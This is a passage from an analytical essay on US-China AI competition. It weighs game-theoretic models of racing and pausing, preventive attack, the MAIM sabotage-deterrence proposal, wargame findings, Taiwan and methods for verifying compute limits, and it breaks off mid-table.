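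One of the three dangers they derive from these premises is war, since a rival that expected to be at another state's mercy might attack first. A racing state could escape this danger only if its rival did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win. But a rival that does not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves no time for safety. This is a problem for the strategy of negotiating from a lead, because a lead large enough to give American developers time to be careful would also remove China's best reason not to attack, which is its expectation of winning the race.

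Loss of control is another danger. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner, and if its abilities jumped suddenly enough to leave every rival behind, there would be little time to work out how to control it. Even if a superintelligence were controlled, the few people in command of it could overpower their own government, so the United States might lose its democracy through a race meant to protect it.

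Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint and that moderately reliable verification would be enough to achieve it. But their premise that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage may well be false. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Katzke and Futerman can answer that they assumed the premise only to show that it does not justify racing. That is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, but it doesn't address a government that wants a gradual advantage in trade and weapons. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and he and his colleagues want to win by exporting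 American technology. Mateusz adds that a race could leave both countries worse off even if neither could gain a decisive advantage, since it might end in a standoff like the Cold War.

The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to. A state that cares mostly about survival gains little from dominating others, so it has little reason to race alone. A state that wants dominance might value racing alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Some American writing on AI expresses goals beyond survival, such as Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", and a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the United States wants dominance.

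Their argument also depends on the size of a risk they decline to estimate. In their example, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. Washington regards a Chinese superintelligence as being as bad as loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent. Fear of a disaster that would kill everyone is therefore not enough to stop a rational state, which must also be fairly confident that its rival will not build superintelligence.

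### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much states would have to fear a disaster before pausing made sense. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, a figure chosen in the light of surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins causes none. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both states $C$, which can be more than 1 because extinction may be far worse than victory is good. (Armstrong and his co-authors did not allow for this.)

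If both states pause, a state with a lead $\Delta$ wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta/\sigma)},$$

where a larger $\sigma$ gives luck a larger part in the result. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by $\exp(0.15/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this raises an even chance to 82 percent. A state will stick to a mutual pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-\exp(-0.15/\sigma)\right)(1-P) - 1.$$

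In a winner-takes-all race ($W = 1$) between two equal states, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if both regard an AI disaster as more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But they might still both race out of mistrust, as in the stag hunt. A state would pause while its rival raced only if it regarded a disaster as more than 8.9 times as bad. If the ratio is below 1.6 for both states, both race. If losing is less bad ($W = 0.7$), the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

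The same formulas show what happens when one state is ahead. The table lists the smallest value of $C$ at which each state pauses.

| Lead | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Leader, even if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when the states are level, but this applies only to the leader. The laggard becomes more willing to race as the gap grows, because it expects to lose a careful contest and gains more by gambling. When $C$ is 2, equal states can keep a mutual pause, but with a lead of 0.1, both race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which the paper calls subversion. When $C$ is 4, a lead of 0.2 makes a mutual pause certain, while equal states might still race out of mistrust.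 So in this model, Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when held from a large advantage is true only if Beijing is already very afraid of an AI disaster.

In the model, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence even when both pause, and does so with no risk. This looks more like slow and perfectly careful development than the moratorium in the paper's subtitle. A real ban would take the prize away from both sides, so a leader confident of winning would like it much less than the model's pause.

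The paper argues that fear of losing control is growing, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. It cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, researchers' letters, and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This argument is the weakest part of the paper. Trump revoked one of its examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, on his first day back in office, and the paper cites almost nothing about what Chinese leaders fear. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also shares an author, Leonard Dung, with *Against racing to AGI* and the *Triple Risk* paper, so the three are not independent.

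### Is China racing?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is among American companies and that China is not part of it. They report that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national goal and that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt it is imminent. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing wants companies throughout the economy to adopt AI, partly to move away from low-cost exports.

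Official documents mostly support the view that China is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies and had no end point for one country to reach first. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI would require, and this is perhaps stronger evidence than the documents. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

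Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American companies, however, spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Mallaby's translator also expected the Communist Party to press ahead.

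On balance, China is competing hard in AI but has no state crash programme for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it does not "yet" appear bent on such a race. The "yet" is sensible because Chinese companies are probably only six to ten months behind, so Beijing could change its mind and start from a strong position. A government that treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, also has good reason to want better models.

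If this is right, it weakens part of the case for coercion, because Washington would be pressing China to quit a race it has not fully joined. Beijing might give up relatively little by accepting a ceiling on the largest training runs, which would make a deal easier. But an American lead towards superintelligence would also frighten Beijing less, giving Washington less leverage. American officials could try to change that by persuading Beijing that superintelligence would be decisive, but Beijing might then conclude that it should build one itself.

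### How talk of a race can help to start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could become true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West. In the stag hunt, the story lowers each side's estimate of $p$, the chance that the other will hold back. If both estimates fall far enough, both states race, although neither wanted to.

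An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors describes how this might happen. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The following spring, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international AI regulation with two Chinese scientists.

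Chinese scholars make similar complaints. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, objects that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates in Washington. Another text from the same centre, Tsinghua University's CISS, argues that when governments see AI as a contest, they prioritise speed, and sharing information about risks becomes politically sensitive. They have a point, though Beijing would also benefit if Washington stopped treating it as a competitor and relaxed its chip controls.

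The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. China also contributed, since American alarm dates from 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The chip controls of October 2022 probably did more than any slogan to convince Chinese officials that the United States was hostile, even if the slogans helped bring the controls about.

Few experiments have tested whether hostile language makes people less willing to cooperate. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, American respondents read one of several short articles or none. A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and a third gave the same warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity. The Musk article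 reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, but it had little effect on support for cooperation. The other articles, including the nationalist one, had little effect on either.

This experiment is weaker evidence that hostile framing is harmless than it first appears. GovAI first told every respondent, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Nobody answered the questions without the race frame, so the experiment could not measure the frame's effect. The one clear effect might also be due to chance, since the experiment tested three articles on two policies. Chance is more plausible because the Hawking article contained the same warning but did not produce the effect.

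Falcucci mentions an unnamed study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperating against a common threat. As he admits, the study concerned the public, and leaders make the decisions. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal test on 42 members of a LessWrong chat group, some of whom imagined a sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI before estimating the chances of cooperation. The title suggests that the scenario raised their estimates, but the group is far too small and unusual for the result to be strong evidence.

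Polls suggest that most American voters are not persuaded by the case for racing. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if this meant ceding the lead to China. Voters would find that harder to accept after a Chinese breakthrough than in a poll, and preferring strict rules at home is not the same as supporting a treaty. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), survey respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international regulation of AI over national regulation. American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

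## Sabotage and attack as answers to a rival's lead

A Chinese government that expected to lose the race could also try to stop the American effort by force. Political scientists call a war preventive when a state starts it because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues point out that states afraid of a rival's decisive gain in power have fought such wars before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among five credible AI catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. They find it most plausible when the commitment problem arises and the leading state cannot convince others that it won't use AGI to dominate them.

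Suppose that an American breakthrough would cost China $D$ in security, and that Beijing thinks the breakthrough will come with probability $p$. An attack on the American project would prevent the loss with probability $s$, and would cost China $k$ in retaliation and lost trade whether or not it worked. Attacking is then better than waiting if

$$s\,p\,D > k.$$

The temptation grows with $D$, the expected shift in power. The two probabilities tend to move in opposite directions over time. At first few officials believe that a breakthrough is coming. Near the end most of them do, but the project may be too advanced or too well defended to stop. With $D$ at 60, the figures might look like this:

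| Stage of the American project | Beijing's belief in a breakthrough ($p$) | Chance that an attack works ($s$) | Expected benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 80% | 9.6 |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 21.6 |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 5.4 |

An attack that brings China losses of 15 is worth making only in the middle stage, and one that brings losses of 30 never is. An untraceable cyberattack might bring losses of only 5, and would be worth trying at every stage if it were as likely to work. The danger therefore peaks when the rival has come to believe in the shift and can still prevent it, rather than rising steadily with the lead.

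The shift may be smaller than many people fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures, such as decoys, unpredictable movement and command systems cut off from outside networks. He adds that the attacker can never test its plan in the real world. But Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

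For now, disbelief in powerful AI probably protects both countries. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, discusses a RAND paper on preventive attack in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. He asks whether it is better to explain the technology to leaders or mostly to avoid the subject, if believing in powerful AI makes them more likely to go to war. He notes that most people would want to inform policymakers, but he doesn't think that answer is beyond doubt.

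The leading state might also attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider states that go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as states that want to deny them to a rival. An American government that saw its lead shrinking could therefore also have a motive to attack preventively.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

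In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang propose deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, an allusion to mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, the threat is to disable a project before its owner can use it, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

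Each side would watch mainly for an "intelligence recursion", the strategy's term for a large number of AI systems carrying out AI research without people. A recursion might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, or lead to a loss of control that threatens its allies as well as its enemies. The strategy arranges the responses as an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities to wider hostilities, so that the target can back down at each step.

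The authors think states already have both the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Frontier developers need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies also need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. The authors mainly want to make such sabotage more orderly. They recommend that rivals discuss which activities would provoke it and agree on ways to check each other's projects. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that others see it as an escalation.

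Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other's projects from the recommendation that they should build a stable system on that threat. Some of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Evidence that China would attack an American project supports the prediction, but someone who accepts the prediction can still think a system built on the threat of sabotage is too dangerous.

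Three RAND analysts object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. This reply is reasonable if the leader seeks dominance, but weaker if the leader is a company building a product for sale, because its government may honestly believe that it has done nothing hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

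### Can a rival see the line before someone crosses it?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests the proposal against the standard conditions for deterrence. The rival must clearly communicate a red line that it can monitor and that a state has to cross to take the forbidden action. The rival also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the state's gain from the action, and the state must take harms and gains into account when it decides.

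Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it comes too late. If it ran quickly, the rival might not identify it in time to respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, automating a little more research each month without giving its rival a clear reason to act. An earlier line could be drawn at the abilities that make a recursion possible, but these would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, since a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict these abilities, and they can add to them after training ends.

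Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is only partial, because a blackout is a single event that everyone notices, whereas a company might move from AI-assisted to autonomous research over a year without announcing it. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. The research is not fully autonomous, so it does not cross the line in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But a Chinese threat against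 work that American companies have already begun would be compellence, which Sechser's data suggest is harder than deterrence.

Delaney expects China to follow events inside American AI projects fairly well, because the companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. He adds that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than learning about it through spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would show them more of what their rivals are doing. MIRI calls this circular, since the threat depends on a red line that the state making it can monitor only after it has won the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

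Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute that frontier training requires. A foreign government could detect these activities more easily, but a line there would also forbid much harmless and profitable AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that merely because the other threatens it.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

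Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined project, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version after interference. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are spread across different operators and locations, so their owners might detect an attack and switch off the power before it reached most of the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja give more weight to the fact that the main data centres are few and large.

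But a delay might be all China needs if it is close behind. Delaney defines success as attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. A six-month delay would cancel three-quarters of an eight-month lead but only a quarter of a 24-month lead, the most Anthropic hopes for. Sabotage therefore helps a rival most when it is close behind and has the least reason to be desperate. The benefit shrinks if the United States retaliates against Chinese projects. If both countries worked at half speed, China would need sixteen months instead of eight to close the same gap.

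RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models sabotage and attack between the United States and China. In the model, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, yet the two states end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility of preemptive strikes or sudden "wonder weapons" worsens the outcome. They sabotage each other largely because the model starts from a prisoner's dilemma. States in a trust dilemma would have a way to avoid this result.

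A different objection concerns what the threat would take from its target. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND commentary that called MAIM coercive, argue that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked. Such a state might as well carry on and hope. Suppose that racing is worth 100 if the project survives, and that successful sabotage costs the racer $X$ beyond the lost project. If stopping is worth $A$, racing no longer pays once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds

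$$\frac{100-A}{100+X}.$$

| Value of stopping ($A$) | Extra loss if sabotaged ($X$) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 50 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 55% |
| 40 | 50 | 40% |

The top row is the case Rehman and his co-authors describe. A saboteur can lower the threshold by raising $X$, for example by threatening things unrelated to AI, but Abecassis warns that such punishment is more likely to escalate than an attack limited to the project. In this example, giving the target something for stopping lowers the threshold more than the heavier punishment does. Abecassis also acknowledges that risk-averse leaders might give up at a lower threshold than this kind of calculation suggests, because they would hate to lose so large an investment.

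Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose a slower method than recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a more modest claim than saying that sabotage would deter the state, and it assumes that the rivals would interpret the state's behaviour correctly. They might not, because the state could be protecting its data centres only because others had threatened them.

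### Whether the threat is believable and the fighting stays limited

Delaney divides the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American work by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They are one researcher's guesses, but a plan that carried anything like that risk would need a very large benefit to justify it.

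The threat is most believable when it involves the mildest measures, such as cyberattacks, which governments already treat as a normal part of their rivalry. Missile strikes on another country's data centres would break with how nuclear powers have behaved. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. They add that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion could make a government equally bold. Delaney points out that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might take another one for a bluff.

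Wildeford and Delaney raise other doubts in their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of them. One doubt is that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursion could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. Another is that governments may lack the foresight to act, to which they reply that security officials in both countries already understand the stakes. Their evidence for the Chinese side is thin, since they say only that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones.

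Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker, because the risk of losing the project is enough to discourage the victim. Yet they want early sabotage to serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line. A victim that does not know who attacked it cannot tell whose line it crossed or what would end the attacks. The attacker would have to choose between hiding, which lowers the risk of retaliation, and signalling, which the escalation ladder requires. Mueller argues that the victim has a related problem, since it cannot credibly threaten to punish an attack it may be unable to trace.

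Several features of AI could make attacks hard to contain once they have begun. Data centres support the civilian economy and the armed forces as well as AI research, so the victim may think an attack on them is larger than the attacker intended. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which could leave each side confident of winning. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and faster, more automated weapons would leave its leaders less time to find out.

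The RAND commentary raises the possibility that a state could attack because of bad intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree this could happen, but blame the race to superintelligence itself. They are right that the incentive to attack would exist without their proposal. Still, a government that has prepared its attacks and told its forces when to launch them will probably act on a false alarm sooner than one that has not.

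### What players have done in wargames

Because no state has openly attacked another's AI project to prevent superintelligence, some researchers have turned to games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which usually four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and other leading actors in the race. Its developers found that technology companies in the game generally fall into a race and assure governments that they care about safety while often neglecting it internally. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world, and the developers have become more worried about this over time. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI in the game without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable.

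Abecassis has seen a milder pattern in two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he calls his sample limited.

In both accounts of the games, players who feel threatened try to interfere with their rivals. The accounts differ on how far the interference goes, and neither gives the share of games that ended in open fighting. Players may also be bolder than ministers because their decisions don't put lives at risk. The organisers have also told them that powerful AI is coming, which is the question real governments find hardest to settle. A wargame therefore starts with a high $p$ in the calculation above, so it is better evidence about what convinced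 leaders would do than about how likely they are to become convinced.

### Taiwan

China could hurt the American effort without attacking the United States, because TSMC makes most of the best AI chips in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan, and Washington is deliberately unclear about whether it would defend the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to this tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. They think the danger would grow if each side thought the island's factories might decide the race. They do not claim that China would invade to stop an American superintelligence, but the FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites suggests that fear of AGI might itself move Beijing to act.

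A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would be a clumsy form of sabotage. American data centres would keep running on the chips they have, so the immediate effect would be to stop their growth. China would also face economic reprisals and possibly American forces. But export controls have already cut China off from much of what TSMC makes, so it would lose less than it once would have if the factories stopped. Delaney argues that a war over Taiwan begun for other reasons would make attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States seem much less outlandish.

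### The lead that provokes

Negotiating from a lead works only if Beijing believes the lead matters, but that belief also makes an attack more attractive. Suppose that in the early stage of the first example, while an attack still has an 80 percent chance of working, American officials persuade Beijing that a breakthrough is coming. If this raises $p$ from 20 to 60 percent, the expected benefit of attacking rises from 9.6 to 28.8, well above the cost of 15. Washington would then have given Beijing a reason to attack at once.

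Aschenbrenner's plan is especially exposed to this problem. Rendall and colleagues observe that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it at an acceptable cost. Amodei's more moderate lead would give China less to fear. But Hendrycks and Khoja quote his sentence about a "durable advantage" to show that AI companies are planning for a recursion, and Chinese officials can read that sentence too.

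An offer can reduce the danger if it limits what China expects to lose. If Beijing believed an agreement would cut the loss from 60 to 20, the benefit of attacking would fall from 28.8 back to 9.6. Rehman's co-author Michael Mazarr takes roughly this view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks and attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation to racing but think carefully designed deterrent threats might help discourage a rival from racing.

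These proposals conflict most directly with MAIM over resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt. In the example, protection that cut an attack's chance of working from 80 to 30 percent would reduce its benefit to 10.8, even if Beijing were convinced that a breakthrough was near. Hendrycks and his co-authors want projects to remain vulnerable because vulnerability restrains them. Protection would also take years and a great deal of money. A rival that saw it being built would know that it was losing its chance to attack, so the early months of such a programme might be the most dangerous.

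Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the long period of uncertainty before AGI, which she thinks does more to cause miscalculation than AGI itself would. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees, because fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. A faster race would also give a frightened government less time to check its spies' reports, and competitors have little reason to be as open as Kreps's argument requires.

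The possibility of sabotage also gives China some leverage. Delaney thinks that a Chinese government worried enough to attack American projects would probably be willing to limit its own if the United States slowed down too, and that this would make Washington more willing to agree. The bargain would then depend on what each country could do to the other, and the American lead would matter less than advocates of the strategy expect.

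## What an agreement on AI would need

An agreement between the United States and China could cover anything from a telephone line to a halt in AI training. Terms are hardest to agree on when an honest party would lose a lot if the other cheated. A government can accept a rival's unverified promise to report accidents, but it would be reckless to stop its own most advanced AI work in return for an unverified promise that the rival would stop too.

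### Terms that need little checking

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings, and the US government announced a channel for AI incidents after Trump and Xi met that September. Neither country could easily tell if the other had kept quiet about an accident, but both would be no worse off than if they had no channel. The think tank guesses that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about its own laboratories than about an American company rushing out a model the company cannot control. If so, Beijing has good reason to want the warnings.

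Shared testing methods are somewhat harder, because the governments would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The post asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and technological competition, and said Washington should first investigate and audit its own companies. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition of such threats and widening it later. Even then, each side would probably withhold some tests, because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information.

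The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, arguing that such research gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage. This is plausible for methods of detecting deception in a model, but less plausible for methods of training a model to follow instructions, because these also make it a better product.

A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions is almost impossible to verify. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but neither government would let the other examine its command software, and either could change that software overnight. The nuclear promise may hold anyway, because a country whose faulty program launched its missiles would suffer the retaliation. That incentive is weaker for drones and air defences, where waiting for a person to decide may mean losing the fight.

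### Checking a limit on training

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes this answer to explain why verification matters.

Most proposals would limit how many operations anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify a limit. The strictest would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and the loosest would allow up to $10^{27}$, a thousand times as many. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations have high-impact capabilities and puts extra duties on their developers.

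Verification would begin with each country declaring its data centres and what their chips had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared models came from the declared code and data, and that the models passed the tests the agreement required. Inspectors would also need to know that the declared data centres had done only the declared work, and that no undeclared data centres existed.

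Checking a declared data centre resembles an audit. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, performs about $10^{25}$ operations in a month. If its owner declares a training run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, inspectors have to account for the other $4 \times 10^{24}$. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle for part of the month. Inspectors could also repeat random pieces of the declared run on a separate cluster that both countries trusted and compare the results. Devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to make such records even if neither country trusts the other's processors.

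Methods for verifying compliance with an AI agreement are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Baker and colleagues assess six largely independent ways to verify compliance, some of which rely on people.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness | Assessment by |
|---|---|---|---|
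| Cloud providers' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but only one provider at a time | Ansari |
| Power meters | That a large cluster is running | Usable now as a rough check | Ansari |
| Software that recognises AI training | What kind of work the chips are doing | 95 percent accurate with cooperative owners, untested against deliberate evasion | Ansari |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear | Baker and colleagues |
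| Network taps and sensors | That a declared run really took place | Needs substantial research before it is hard to evade | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip performs | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely | Ansari |

If work on built-in meters had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and early 2034. Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm of agents within a year, and the two futures Anthropic describes are set in 2028. An agreement in time for either would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and informants. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

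Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. They think governments could likely verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given substantial political will and some participation by the monitored countries. This conflicts with Ansari's view less than it seems to, because governments can do without advanced technology if they accept a cruder agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can have the power cut and check that it stays off. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, in which inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. But a shutdown would cut off everyone who uses AI on those machines, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

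Inspections would expose the models and code that each side most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest tools that check a claim without revealing the underlying data, but many of these do not exist yet. They also warn that carelessly designed verification could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

### What stays hidden

New chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies make them. China's own chip factories would need inspectors too, since the American-aligned companies that dominate the supply chain do not control them. Existing chips are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a particular company. They expect further work to identify many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

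The table below combines their estimates of what a hidden cluster would look like with the time it would need to reach three possible limits, again at 40 percent of maximum speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Outward signs without concealment | Time to $10^{24}$ | Time to $10^{25}$ | Time to $10^{27}$ |
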